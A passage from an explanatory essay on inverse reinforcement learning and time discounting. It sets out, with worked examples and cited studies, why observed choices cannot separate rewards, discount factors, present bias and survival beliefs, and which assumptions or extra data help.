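But rewards that depend on what happens next have another ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Choices depend only on the average reward an action is expected to bring. Suppose the beneficiaries of a programme have a 50% chance of surviving to receive it. A reward of 10 if they survive and nothing otherwise has the same average as a reward of 5 in both cases, so choices made at those odds can't distinguish the two. If survival becomes certain, the programme is worth 10 under the first reward and 5 under the second. A learned reward may therefore fit the choices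 perfectly and still treat the programme as equally good whether or not anyone survives. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behaviour can give that action any expected value.

### Small errors in the discount factor

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that with nearly all the usual behavioural models, assuming the wrong discount factor γ can lead to a reward with the wrong best actions. This result counts any difference in the best actions as a failure, and the paper suggests that a small error in γ would presumably do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures how far the learned reward is from the true one. It finds that if potential shaping leaves the behaviour unchanged, no error in γ is small enough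 to guarantee that the learned reward is close to the true one.

In the investment example, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.91 changes the log-odds by 0.01 × B, where B is the benefit. That is 0.2 if B is 20, but 1 if B is 100, which is enough to turn −0.9 into +0.1 and reverse the advice. The choices put no upper limit on B, so the error could be arbitrarily large. If an analyst can establish from other information that B is at most 20, an error of 0.01 in γ can shift the log-odds by at most 0.2.

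A mistake about the amount of noise is much less serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* shows that the softmax model is robust to any error in σ, because such an error only multiplies all the rewards by the same number.

### People whose preferences change with time

So far γ has been constant, but people often discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, as with the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kt). Only under constant-rate (exponential) discounting does a person never change their mind merely because time has passed. With any other kind, the behavioural model must include how the person responds to their own changing preferences.

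Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym example. A person can buy a membership (reward −1) or go home (0). If they buy, they can exercise at the next step (−16) and enjoy the benefits one step later (+30), or go home from the gym (0). They discount hyperbolically with k = 1, so the rewards at the three steps have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, while going home is worth zero. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is immediate and its benefits are one step away, so it is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is better. Skalse and Abate compare resolute people with the naive and sophisticated people that Evans and colleagues also modelled.

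| Type of person | How they plan | What they do | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Makes the best plan at the start and keeps to it | Buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | Makes a new plan at every step and expects to keep to it | Buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Predicts their own later choices and plans around them | Goes home without buying | 0 |

All three types would behave identically under exponential discounting, but under hyperbolic discounting each makes different choices, even with the same reward and discount functions. An analyst who knows exactly how steeply someone discounts therefore still needs to know which type of person they are.

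Resolute people are the hardest to model because their choice in a given situation depends on when they made their plan. Suppose someone values a reward by dividing it by one plus the number of steps until it arrives, and they can take a reward of 2 immediately or a reward of 3 one step later. If they plan on the spot, they take the 2, because the later reward is worth only 1.5 to them. If they planned two steps earlier, the rewards were worth 2/3 and 3/4, so they planned to wait, and a resolute person keeps to that plan.

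Skalse and Abate add softmax noise to each type and ask how much the behaviour reveals. Under the softmax rule, behaviour depends only on the differences between the values of the actions in a situation, so changing all the values by the same amount has no effect. Theorem 6 shows that, for sophisticated people, two sets of rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when the action values they give differ by the same amount for every action in a situation. Theorem 7 shows the same for naive people. Skalse and Abate have no exact result for resolute people.

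This is potential shaping adapted to other kinds of discounting, and it again leaves one number per situation undetermined. But the altered reward no longer has a simple formula. It depends on the environment and has to be computed backwards from the final step.

### Why a known discount function is not enough

If someone's discounting is partly impatience, removing the impatience means finding the best action for the learned reward under a different discount function. Theorems 8 and 9 show that the learned reward generally does not determine that action, even when the analyst knows the person's own discount function exactly. Both theorems cover resolute, naive and sophisticated people.

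By Theorem 8, if any two discount functions differ at some delay that can occur, there is an environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the person's own discounting but different behaviour under the other discounting. The proof uses a choice between something immediate and something delayed, like the choice between the two pollution programmes.

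Suppose the analyst knows that the person gives half weight to outcomes 25 years away, but not how much the person values either programme. One reward function assigns 100 to the present programme and 160 to the later one. Discounting reduces the 160 to 80, so the difference is 20. Subtracting 70 from the present programme's original value and 140 from the later one's gives a second reward function, with values of 30 and 20. Discounting reduces the 20 to 10, so the difference is still 20. With σ = 20, both reward functions predict that the person chooses the present programme 73% of the time. Without discounting, the later programme has the higher value under the first function (160 to 100), but the present programme has the higher value under the second (30 to 20).

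In the survey, the assumption that every life counts equally rules out the altered rewards. The choices alone could not.

Theorem 8 guarantees that such an environment exists, but not that such environments are common. Theorem 9 covers nearly all environments of the kind Skalse and Abate study. It requires only that the person's choice affects the chance of reaching at least one later situation and that the two discount functions differ at a delay of one step.

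The second condition is easy to meet. Hyperbolic discounting with weight 1/(1 + 0.04t) and constant discounting at 2.8% a year agree at a delay of 25 years, but at one year they give weights of about 0.962 and 0.973. Theorem 9 therefore applies to an analyst who replaces one with the other.

The method in the proof also works on the gym example. It adds 20 to the reward for buying a membership and subtracts 40 from the reward for each option at the gym. The rewards are now +19 for buying, −56 for exercising, −40 for going home from the gym and still +30 for the benefits. At the start, a loss of 40 one step away counts as a loss of 20, which cancels the addition, so buying and exercising is still worth 19 − 28 + 10 = 1. At the gym, both options are worse by 40, so going home is still better by 1. Resolute, naive and sophisticated people all behave as they did before.

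The two reward functions describe different people. The original person dislikes exercise but values its results highly. The other enjoys signing up but is miserable at the gym whatever they do there. Without discounting, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 to the original person, who should go to the gym. It is worth 19 − 56 + 30 = −7 to the other, who should stay at home. The recommendations still conflict with a moderate discount factor of 0.9 per step, which gives values of 8.9 and −7.1.

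A developer in this position would know the person's discount function, their type and every action they would take, but not what a patient version of them should do. Separating the discount rate into its components would not solve this by itself. The developer could learn that all of the discounting was impatience, decide to remove it, and still have two reward functions under which opposite actions are best.

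### How far these results reach

Skalse and Abate's theorems apply to episodic environments, where each episode ends within a fixed number of steps. This restriction is necessary because hyperbolic weights fall so slowly that their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. A reward of 1 at every step forever would therefore have infinite value, and two such futures could not be compared. Choices that end within 25 years, or within 1,000, satisfy the restriction, but decisions about a future with no fixed end satisfy it only if the analyst chooses a final date.

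The theorems also assume the analyst sees the person in only one environment, with one set of probabilities for what follows each action. A reward function altered to fit the gym example may not fit the same person's behaviour in another environment, so records from several environments could rule out some of the alternatives.

Rawat and Rust point to work showing that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices. In the investment example, a subsidy worth 1 unit of reward, paid at the moment of investing, raises the log-odds of investing from −0.9 to 0.1 whether the stakes are small or large. An analyst can therefore predict that about 52% of people will invest with the subsidy, without knowing which reward function is correct.

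Finally, the theorems show that a misleading reward function exists, but not how often an algorithm would select it. When several rewards fit equally well, many algorithms have a built-in bias toward some of them, such as those with smaller numbers. In the investment example, that bias would favour small stakes over large ones and lead to the advice that a patient person should not invest. That advice may be correct, but it would come from the algorithm's bias, since the person's choices fit the large stakes equally well.

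## Assumptions and extra data that recover a discount rate

The person in the earlier example has three options in each of ten situations, and their choices reveal 20 independent log-odds. To explain these, an analyst has to find 20 rewards (with one option per situation set to zero), a discount factor γ, and 300 probabilities for the person's beliefs about what follows each action. This gives 321 unknowns and only 20 known quantities. Rawat and Rust give the general form of this count.

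Most studies deal with the 300 beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people believe the true probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from records. That leaves 21 unknowns, so one more equation might be enough to determine γ.

### Variables that change only the future

An exclusion restriction can provide that equation. Suppose households in two towns can install a heat pump this year at the same cost, but electricity will become cheaper in the first town next year. When it does, 90% of pump owners there use the pump instead of their old boiler, compared with 50% in the second town.

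Next year's choices show how much owning a pump is worth. If using the boiler has a reward of zero, the softmax rule implies that having both options is worth −ln(share of owners who use the boiler). This is 2.30 in the first town and 0.69 in the second. Households without a pump have only the boiler, which is worth zero. If installing costs c, and we measure rewards in units of noise, this year's log-odds of installing are

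first town: −c + 2.30γ

second town: −c + 0.69γ

The analyst doesn't know c, but subtracting one line from the other removes it:

difference in log-odds = 1.61γ

Abbring and Daljord call an equation like this a moment condition. Its only unknown is the discount factor, γ. If 50% of households install a pump in the first town and 19% do in the second, the log-odds differ by 1.45, so γ is 0.90.

Abbring and Daljord describe a case from Medicare Part D, the US public insurance for prescription drugs. Once their drug costs for the year passed $275, patients paid 25% of further costs until the total reached $2,510, then the full cost until it reached $5,726. Two patients in the 25% range pay the same for a prescription today, but the one closer to $2,510 is more likely to face full prices later in the year. Forward-looking patients cut back before they reach that limit, while short-sighted patients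 cut back only when they reach it.

The restriction here is that a prescription benefits both patients equally. This is debatable, because the patient closer to the limit has already bought more drugs and may be sicker. Sicker patients would keep buying for a reason unrelated to discounting, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that they are short-sighted.

Sometimes the data show that a restriction is false. If only 12% of households in the second town had installed a pump, the log-odds would differ by 1.99 and γ would be 1.24. No discount factor below 1 fits, so at least one assumption must be wrong. But a false restriction can also give a believable answer. Suppose people in the first town get an extra reward of 0.5 for installing a pump because their neighbours approve. The original difference of 1.45 is then 0.5 + 1.61γ, and the true discount factor is 0.59. An analyst who assumes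 equal present rewards would still report 0.90 and could not detect the error from the data.

A survey can be designed to satisfy the restriction. In the pollution survey, the number of lives saved in 25 years can be changed without changing the present programme, so D(25) could be inferred from the answers. Records of real behaviour rarely contain a variable that works this way for outcomes 25 years away. A discount factor estimated from drug purchases is a poor substitute, because estimates differ greatly between kinds of choice.

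### Why several discount factors can fit

In the heat pump example the consequences end after one year. When they continue, the moment condition has a term for each later year:

difference in log-odds = a₁γ + a₂γ² + a₃γ³ + …

The analyst can calculate every coefficient from recorded choices and from how often one situation follows another. Each coefficient measures how much the two situations' prospects differ a given number of years ahead, if the person takes the reference option, whose reward is zero, in the years between.

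The coefficients can have opposite signs. Suppose one situation is better by 1 next year but worse by 1 the year after, and the log-odds differ by 0.21. Then γ − γ² = 0.21, which has two solutions, 0.3 and 0.7. A person with γ = 0.7 cares much more about the future than a person with γ = 0.3, but both give the same log-odds because the later disadvantage cancels 70% of the earlier advantage for the first person and only 30% for the second.

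In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, people choose an option 50% of the time in one situation and 49% in another. Discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit these choices exactly. If the periods are years, they correspond to discount rates of about 108% and 5%.

The number of solutions is still limited. Unless the right-hand side is the same for every γ, it can equal the observed difference only at isolated points. Abbring and Daljord proved that the number of solutions is finite once we exclude values of γ very close to 1. Abbring and colleagues later showed that there can be no more solutions than situations.

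Some problems have only one solution, as in John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses. A new engine resets a bus's mileage to zero, so two buses with different mileages have the same prospects once Zurcher replaces both engines. Only a₁ remains in the equation, which is then as simple as the one for heat pumps. But the exclusion restriction is doubtful for buses, because a bus with more miles on its engine probably costs more to run now.

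A second exclusion restriction can also rule out false solutions. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only 0.90 satisfies both. But this method is sensitive to sampling noise. When they added noise too small to change any choice probability at two decimal places, the solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, with none in common. Allowing for the noise, the data were consistent with any discount factor from 0.10 to 0.28 or from 0.79 to 0.91.

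An analyst should therefore plot how far each value of γ is from satisfying the moment conditions before reporting an estimate. If the plot has two separate low points, the analyst should report two ranges and work out what each implies for the decision. A program that searches for a single best value would not show that there are two.

### Present bias and long-run discounting

With present bias, the weights on this year and the following years are 1, bδ, bδ², bδ³ and so on, where b is the present-bias factor and δ is the long-run discount factor.

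Choices between this year and next year reveal only the product bδ, but for decisions about the distant future, the split between b and δ matters far more than the product. If the product is 0.9, an outcome 25 years away has a weight of 0.9 when b = 0.9 and δ = 1, but only 0.07 when b = 1 and δ = 0.9.

Abbring and colleagues study people who correctly foresee their own present bias. They show that two exclusion restrictions and three periods of choices can usually separate b from δ. Choices in the second period give bδ, because only one period remains. In the first period, the difference in log-odds between two situations with the same present reward has the form

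A·bδ + B·(bδ)² + C·bδ·δ

where the analyst can calculate A, B and C from the data. The first two terms contain only the product. The long-run factor δ appears separately only in the last term, because the person in period one weighs period three against period two using δ, but knows that in period two they will use bδ.

The estimate of δ therefore depends on one term, which may be small. If C = 0.1 and bδ = 0.4, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds changes the estimate of δ by 0.25.

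Abbring and colleagues tested this on simulated choices by a million people with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Their method recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. With randomly sampled choices, the product bδ stayed close to 0.4 across estimates from 100 data sets, but the separate estimates of b and δ were imprecise. A model without present bias, fitted to the same kind of data, gave a discount factor of 0.40. An analyst using that model would have a precise estimate and no sign that it combined b and δ.

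They report the same difficulty with households' margarine purchases, where changes in rival brands' prices provide thousands of exclusion restrictions. The version they wrote in 2020 and posted in 2025 omits the estimates because the data are proprietary, so the simulation is the better evidence.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals instead. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefers two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Let u(1) and u(2) be the values of one and two apples, with δ now the factor for a single day. The first choice means that u(1) > bδ·u(2). In the second choice both options are delayed, so b cancels and u(1) < δ·u(2). Together,

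bδ < u(1)/u(2) < δ

so b must be below 1. The argument works even if a second apple is worth much less than the first, which was Cheung's worry about inferring impatience from a single choice of this kind. It does assume that apples will be worth as much to the person next year as today. Someone who is unusually hungry today could make both choices without any present bias.

Questions about one-year delays that start at different dates can also measure b. Suppose a person finds £100 today as good as £125 in a year, and £100 in ten years as good as £105 in eleven. If value is proportional to money, the first answer gives bδ = 0.80 and the second gives δ ≈ 0.95, so b is about 0.84.

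Abbring and colleagues also recommend using demand for commitment as evidence. A person who expects to overspend may lock their savings away, although doing so brings no immediate reward. Someone who discounts at a constant rate has no such reason to pay for fewer options. A lack of demand for commitment proves little, however, since naive people, who don't foresee their own overspending, won't ask for a lock. Abbring and colleagues knew of no study that had formally used commitment to identify discounting in a model of this kind.

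### Observing a person in several environments

Choices in a second environment can show which of several possible rewards is correct. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch (2021) that choices in two environments determine the rewards up to a constant if the discount factor is already known and the environments' transition probabilities differ enough.

The earlier investment example shows why. In it, 29% of people pay a cost c this year to receive a benefit B next year. The table gives three accounts that fit this behaviour and the share of people each predicts would pay in two other environments.

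| Environment | γ = 0.9, c = 5.4, B = 5 | γ = 0.9, c = 18.9, B = 20 | γ = 0.5, c = 5.4, B = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit certain, next year | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| One investment in ten fails | 21% | 6% | 21% |
| Benefit certain, but a year later | 21% | 6% | 4% |

Suppose the analyst observes that 21% invest when one investment in ten fails. This rules out the second account, which has large stakes, but not the third, because a change in the odds reveals only the product γB, which is 4.5 in both remaining accounts. An analyst who knew that γ was 0.9 could now calculate the rewards, but the new environment provides no separate information about γ.

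Changing when the benefit arrives does help distinguish the accounts, because the future term becomes γ²B. The first and third accounts then predict 21% and 4%. The analyst can therefore learn a discount factor from a new environment only if that environment changes the timing.

This method assumes that the person's rewards stay the same across environments and that the person knows the environment has changed. If no combination of c, B and γ fits all the shares, one of these assumptions has failed. A benefit delayed by another year might also disappear during that year, and a person who thinks so will seem more impatient.

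### Observing people with different horizons

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses observations of several people who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors in an intensive care unit may agree on what a good recovery is but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator.

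With one person, an analyst who assumes γ when the true factor is γ* can still fit the behaviour by changing the reward r(s) of each situation to

r(s) + (γ* − γ)·V(s)

where V(s) is the value the person places on being in that situation. With several people, a single reward function has to compensate for the errors in all their discount factors at once. Their values V(s) differ because their horizons differ, so an adjustment that works for one person will often fail for another. Each additional person also adds more equations than unknowns.

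Rawat and Rust summarise the result as showing that both rewards and discount factors can be identified from experts with different planning horizons. This is stronger than what Yao and colleagues proved. For a given set of discount factors, their Proposition 2 gives the conditions under which no reward function fits and those under which exactly one does, up to a constant. It does not establish that only the true discount factors will fit.

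The evidence on that point comes from simulations in three small environments, with three experts in each. Yao and colleagues tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination had a reward function that fitted the experts' behaviour. With two experts in the simplest environment, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward function that fitted. About 40% of these reward functions performed poorly on new tasks, although they fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

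The practical algorithms were less exact than the search. In the simplest environment, one algorithm ranked the experts correctly from most to least short-sighted but did not recover their discount factors. The other algorithm accepts approximate matches to the behaviour, so it accepts more combinations.

Before relying on this method, an analyst should check how many combinations of discount factors fit the observed choices. If nearly all do, the group contains too few people or they are too alike. If none do, the people probably don't share a reward function. Assuming a shared reward is demanding for choices about future generations, because two people may be equally patient but differ in how much they care about strangers. If the analyst gives them the same reward for saving a stranger, the analyst can only explain their different choices by different discounting.

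### Beliefs that match the record

The calculations above all assume rational expectations. For heat pumps, the analyst assumed that households correctly foresaw how useful a pump would be next year. Suppose instead that households believe a pump has a 20% chance of breaking down before then, when in fact none do. If their true discount factor is 0.95, they give next year's value a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The analyst would report 0.76 as the discount factor and attribute the whole discount to preferences.

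An implausible estimate can be a sign that the analyst has assumed the wrong beliefs. Abbring and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the margarine data by Daljord and colleagues, which found a discount factor of 0.41 per week. At that rate, a benefit a year away would be worth almost nothing, yet people who buy margarine also save for retirement. It seems more likely that shoppers pay little attention to future margarine prices than that they are this impatient. Asking them what they expect would test this directly, and the analyst could then put their stated beliefs into the model.

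For the distant future, there may be no record of past outcomes for people's beliefs to match. An insurer can count how many boilers fail in a year, but there is no similar data on humanity's chance of surviving the next 300 years. An analyst who assumes rational expectations about such an outcome has to choose someone's forecast and assume that the person whose choices are being studied shares it.

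Researchers can also use the same reasoning to infer beliefs from known rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues analyzed where professional tennis players chose to aim each serve. The researchers could reasonably assume that winning the game is worth 1 to the server and losing it is worth 0. By also restricting the form of the players' beliefs, they could infer from the serves how the players thought each direction affected their chance of winning.

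Tennis suits this method because the aim is clear and a game is too short for discounting to matter much. In the pollution survey, the analyst would have to assume that the respondent values every life equally, regardless of when it is saved or whose it is. The half weight on later lives would then imply that the respondent believes the later programme has a 50% chance of failing. But the analyst would have reached that conclusion by assuming that pure time preference and partiality are zero.

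### What the recovered factor contains

Even if all these methods worked perfectly for the survey respondent, the analyst would learn only the product of the four components. For example, adding a 10% chance of failure would reduce the weight on later lives from 1/2 to 0.45, whether the 1/2 came from impatience, doubt or partiality.

Present bias has the same problem. A person may discount everything that isn't immediate because any delayed payment might not arrive. The factor b would then measure distrust, although the person's choices would look just like those of someone with a weakness for immediate rewards.

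When good records exist, the analyst can remove part of the composite rate by assuming rational expectations. If similar programmes fail at 1% a year and the respondent knows this, the analyst can subtract 1% from the composite rate of 2.8%, leaving 1.8% for everything else. But if the respondent believed the failure rate was 2%, the analyst would mistake one percentage point of doubt about survival for preference. To avoid this, the analyst needs to measure the respondent's belief about survival, or vary the survival odds while keeping the delay, the beneficiaries and their expected wealth the same.

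## Separating doubt about whether people will exist from time preference

A respondent who gives a life in 25 years half the weight of a life today may doubt that they will live to see the result, or that there will be anyone left to save. Or they may expect the people to exist but doubt that the programme will reach them, since a later government could cancel it.

A developer who wants to keep sound doubts and drop impatience has to separate the risks that the chooser will die, that nobody will exist, and that the programme will be cancelled. The risk of the chooser's death is a reason to discount their pension, but not a stranger's life. The risk that nobody will exist at a given date lowers the value of every programme with benefits at that date, except programmes that reduce this risk. The risk of cancellation differs between programmes, and the developer may know more about it than the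 respondent did. When the benefits go to other people, S(t) is therefore the chance that those people exist multiplied by the chance that the benefit reaches them if they do.

### Why a constant hazard looks like impatience

The economist Menahem Yaari published the standard treatment in 1965. In his model, a person plans their spending over a life of unknown length, weighting the utility of each future year by the chance of being alive then and by a factor for time preference. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, shows that the resulting discount rate is the mortality rate plus the rate of time preference. If both are constant, as in the composite rate r, a mortality rate of 1% a year has the same effect on choices as 1% of pure time preference. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out that an outside observer sees only the total. Halevy also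 applies the model to doubt about whether a reward will be delivered, since a promise may be broken or the reward may disappear.

### Why an uncertain hazard makes the rate fall

People rarely know the hazard. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it is 0.5% a year and a 50% chance that it is 5%. Their expected hazard today is 2.75%. But if people still exist in 100 years, there is a 99% chance that the low hazard is the true one, and the expected hazard falls to 0.55%. These beliefs imply an 11% chance that people will last 300 years, while a constant hazard of 2.75% would imply a chance of less than 0.03%.

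The biologist Peter Sozou worked out the general case in 1998. If f(h) describes how likely the person thinks each hazard is, the chance of lasting until time t is the average

S(t) = ∫ f(h) exp(−ht) dh

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, set out his main result. If f(h) is an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small hazards are likelier than large ones, then

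S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Gabaix and Laibson derived this hyperbolic weight from poor foresight, while other researchers treat it as a preference. With k = 0.2, the formula predicts that people will want two lives in five years, or six in 25 years, for each life today. The medians in the pollution survey were 2.3 and six. But k is also the average hazard at the start, here 20% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the danger to humanity is that high, though some people may think a government programme is that likely to fail.

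Halevy proves more generally that if someone's time preference is constant, they discount later delays less steeply if and only if the hazard falls over time. A falling hazard is plausible for promises, because a promise that has survived a year is probably sound, so one more week adds little doubt. It is less obvious for death, because mortality rises with age after childhood. Halevy answers that people don't know how frail they are, and each year they survive is evidence that they are robust. If they learn enough from this, the learning can outweigh the effect of ageing.

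Halevy's model also suggests a way to tell doubt from present bias. In an earlier example, a person found £100 today as good as £125 in a year, and £100 in ten years as good as £105 in eleven. Either present bias with b = 0.84 or a 16% chance that a promise will fail in its first year could explain these choices. The two explanations predict different choices once the ten years have passed. Someone with present bias will then demand £125 to wait another year, whereas someone who had doubted the promise, and has seen it kept for ten years, will still accept £105. Halevy knew of no experiment in which researchers had asked people again after the delay. The same test works with delays of weeks, so researchers would not need to wait ten years.

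### Impatience from risk aversion alone

Yaari's formula adds the mortality rate to a separate rate of time preference. Bommier proposes an equally simple model with no time preference. In it, people add up the utility of all the years they live, giving each year the same weight, but they are averse to risk about the total. Because dying young is worse after years of saving, they spend early as partial insurance against a life that is both short and poor.

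A two-period example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of dying before the second period, would get one unit of utility in each period, and values a life at the logarithm of its total utility. An extra unit in the second period is worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, because they enjoy it only if they survive. An extra unit in the first period is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55. The second period's weight relative to the first is therefore 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. An analyst using Yaari's model would divide this weight by the 0.9 chance of survival and report a time-preference factor of about 0.91, although this person has no time preference.

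Bommier proves that this confusion is general. If everyone faces the same mortality, his model can match any version of Yaari's with non-negative time preference as closely as one likes. Only differences in mortality can distinguish the two models. In the example, if survival becomes certain, the weight rises to 1 in Bommier's model but only to 0.91 in Yaari's.

Bommier also calculates how falling mortality would have changed a 30-year-old American's discount rate, assuming it was 4% in 1937. By 1960, the rate falls to about 3.75% in Yaari's model and to 2.3% and 2.1% in two versions of Bommier's. After 1960, Bommier's model predicts a slight rise on average, because people who expect a long old age have more to lose by dying early.

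The same reasoning could apply to public choices. Someone averse to risk about humanity's whole future might think a short history would be even worse if its few generations had made sacrifices for successors who never existed. This would lead them to favour present people even if they had no time preference.

### What people's survival expectations explain

As evidence for his model, Bommier cites American studies in which groups with higher mortality discount more steeply, and the gap in discount rates is far larger than the gap in mortality rates. Those groups also differ in income and education, so it helps to ask people directly how long they expect to live.

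In *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009) measured both time preference and expected survival in 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, where AIDS had made age a poor guide to the risk of death. Participants made hypothetical choices, such as 54 rand today or 80 rand in 30 days. They also estimated their chance of being alive in a year, which averaged 82%.

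| Stated chance of surviving the year | People | Average discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 36 | 6.3% |
| 70–80% | 48 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 24 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.4% |

People who gave themselves a higher chance of surviving were more patient, up to a chance of 90%, as Yaari's and Bommier's models both suggest. But people who were certain they would survive were less patient than those at 90%. After Chao and colleagues controlled for age, health, education and other factors, discounting was lowest at a survival chance of about 80%. They had no explanation for why it rose at higher chances. Perhaps "100%" was often a quick answer from people who had not thought about the question.

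The size of the discount rates is more informative than their shape. A 60% chance of surviving the year corresponds to a hazard of 0.14% a day, but people at or below that level discounted at an average of 6.3% a day. Adding the hazard to time preference, as Yaari does, would explain about 1/45 of such a rate for someone at 60%. Much of the rest may reflect urgent need for cash or doubt about payment. The researchers used hypothetical rewards because they could not guarantee delivery.

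Health may also have changed how much the money was worth to people. Chao and colleagues cite evidence that people get less enjoyment from spending when they are ill. If so, someone who expects to be ill next year has a reason to take the money now, even if they are certain to survive.

### Choices reveal only probability times value

Economists call this state-dependent utility: the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world comes about. It makes beliefs hard to infer from choices, because a person's valuation of an uncertain benefit is a sum over possible states s,

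Σ p(s) · u(x, s)

where p(s) is the probability of the state and u(x, s) is the value of outcome x in it. Each probability appears only as a multiplier of a value. If the analyst raises one and lowers the other in proportion, the predicted choices stay the same.

Researchers often try to measure beliefs with bets, but a bet measures belief only if the analyst knows how the value of money to the bettor differs between the possible outcomes. Suppose a homeowner is indifferent between £100 if their street floods and a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of £100. If money is worth the same to them whether or not the street floods, this implies they believe a flood has a 10% chance. If money would be worth twice as much to them after a flood, the same indifference implies a belief of only about 5%.

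A future without people is an extreme case, because no bet can pay anyone in it. When a respondent compares programmes that help future people, that state contributes nothing, so the value of each programme is the chance that the people exist multiplied by the value of helping them. Researchers can infer only this product from the answers, so they cannot separate the probability from the value. This is the ambiguity described earlier as S′-redistribution.

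Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni, economists who worked on state-dependent utility, looked for further choices that would separate probability from value. Drèze studied situations in which people can influence which state comes about. What someone would give up to make a state more likely depends on how good they think that state is. For future people, this would measure how much the respondent values their existence rather than the value of helping them if they exist. Karni and colleagues added choices under hypothetical odds that the researcher states. This suits surveys better, because once the respondent accepts a stated probability, the analyst can divide by it to find the value.

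### Trading certain lives against uncertain ones

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) used stated odds in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, a set of six preregistered studies with 5,095 Americans. In Study 1, 246 people chose between saving one person now for certain and having a chance, varied from 0% to 100%, of saving ten people living 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. Respondents wanted better odds for people further in the future. But this result comes from only 64 of the 246, because the researchers could calculate a switching point only for people who switched options exactly once.

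Study 2a compared saving one present life with saving one future life. One version fixed the present person's chance of being saved at 50% and varied the future person's chance, and the other did the reverse. The weight on the future life is the smaller chance divided by the larger.

| Years away | Future chance as good as 50% now | Implied weight | Present chance as good as 50% in the future | Implied weight |
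|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 0.86 | 36.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 0.83 | 28.5% | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 0.81 | 24.1% | 0.48 |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 0.76 | 21.8% | 0.44 |

The two columns of weights should agree, and the way the researchers calculated switching points probably explains part of the gap. Someone who gives a future life less than half the weight of a present one would need more than a 100% chance to choose it over a 50% chance now. These respondents never switch, so the averages on the left exclude them. The averages on the right are the better guide because they can include these respondents and cover 358 of the 489 people surveyed, compared with 154 on the left.

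Even the lower weights imply little discounting. A weight of 0.73 at 100 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.3% a year, whereas the 2.8% rate in the pollution example would give a weight of 0.06. One possible explanation is that doubt about whether people will exist had caused most of the discount, and stating the odds removed it.

Study 2b, which repeated the comparison with ten future lives instead of one, undermines that conclusion. People who give each future life a weight of 0.73 should choose the future every time, since a 50% chance of saving ten future lives is worth 3.65 present lives. Instead, the 317 of 499 respondents who switched once found that chance as good as a 42.7% chance of saving one person now, barely more than the 36.5% for a single future life. Taken literally, this implies a weight of 0.085 per future life, or a discount rate of 2.5% a year. Respondents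 seem to have compared the percentages and mostly ignored the number of lives. A learning algorithm that assumed each future life has the same weight would infer a discount rate about eight times higher from Study 2b than from Study 2a.

Law and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and distance in time compound each other, because people demand more certainty for future lives than for present ones. They also mention a simpler explanation. If the value of an option is its probability times the value of the life, anyone who values future lives less will ask for better odds on them, so the demand for certainty is just ordinary discounting.

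### Distorted probabilities

Dividing by the stated odds also assumes that people treat a 50% chance as worth half as much as certainty, and many don't. In experiments on risky choice, people react strongly to a small departure from certainty and much less to the same change in the middle of the probability scale.

Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011), in *Viewing the future through a warped lens*, connect this to discounting. If a promise has a chance s of surviving each year, they write the weight on a reward t years away as

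D(t) = w(sᵗ) · exp(−ρt)

where w turns a probability into the weight it has in the person's choices. They use the formula w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), in which α = β = 1 means no distortion. For a hazard h and β = 1, this gives w(S(t)) = exp(−(ht)^α).

If h = 1% a year and α = 0.5 (about the average in their experiment), one year of delay multiplies the value by exp(−0.1), or 0.90, so a 1% doubt looks like a 10% discount. At 25 years the weight is 0.61, compared with 0.78 without distortion. At 100 years both weights are 0.37, and beyond that the distorted weight is higher. A person with no time preference would therefore seem very impatient at first and increasingly patient later.

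The formula also accounts for the experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, in which most people preferred 100 florins now to 110 in a month, but not when each payment had only a 50% chance. Suppose people have a 1% doubt about the later payment. With α = 0.5, the 110 florins are worth about 99.5 to them, so they take the 100. When both payments are 50% chances, the same doubt lowers the chance of the later one from 50% to 49.5%. This reduces its weight by only 0.6%, so they clearly prefer the 110 florins.

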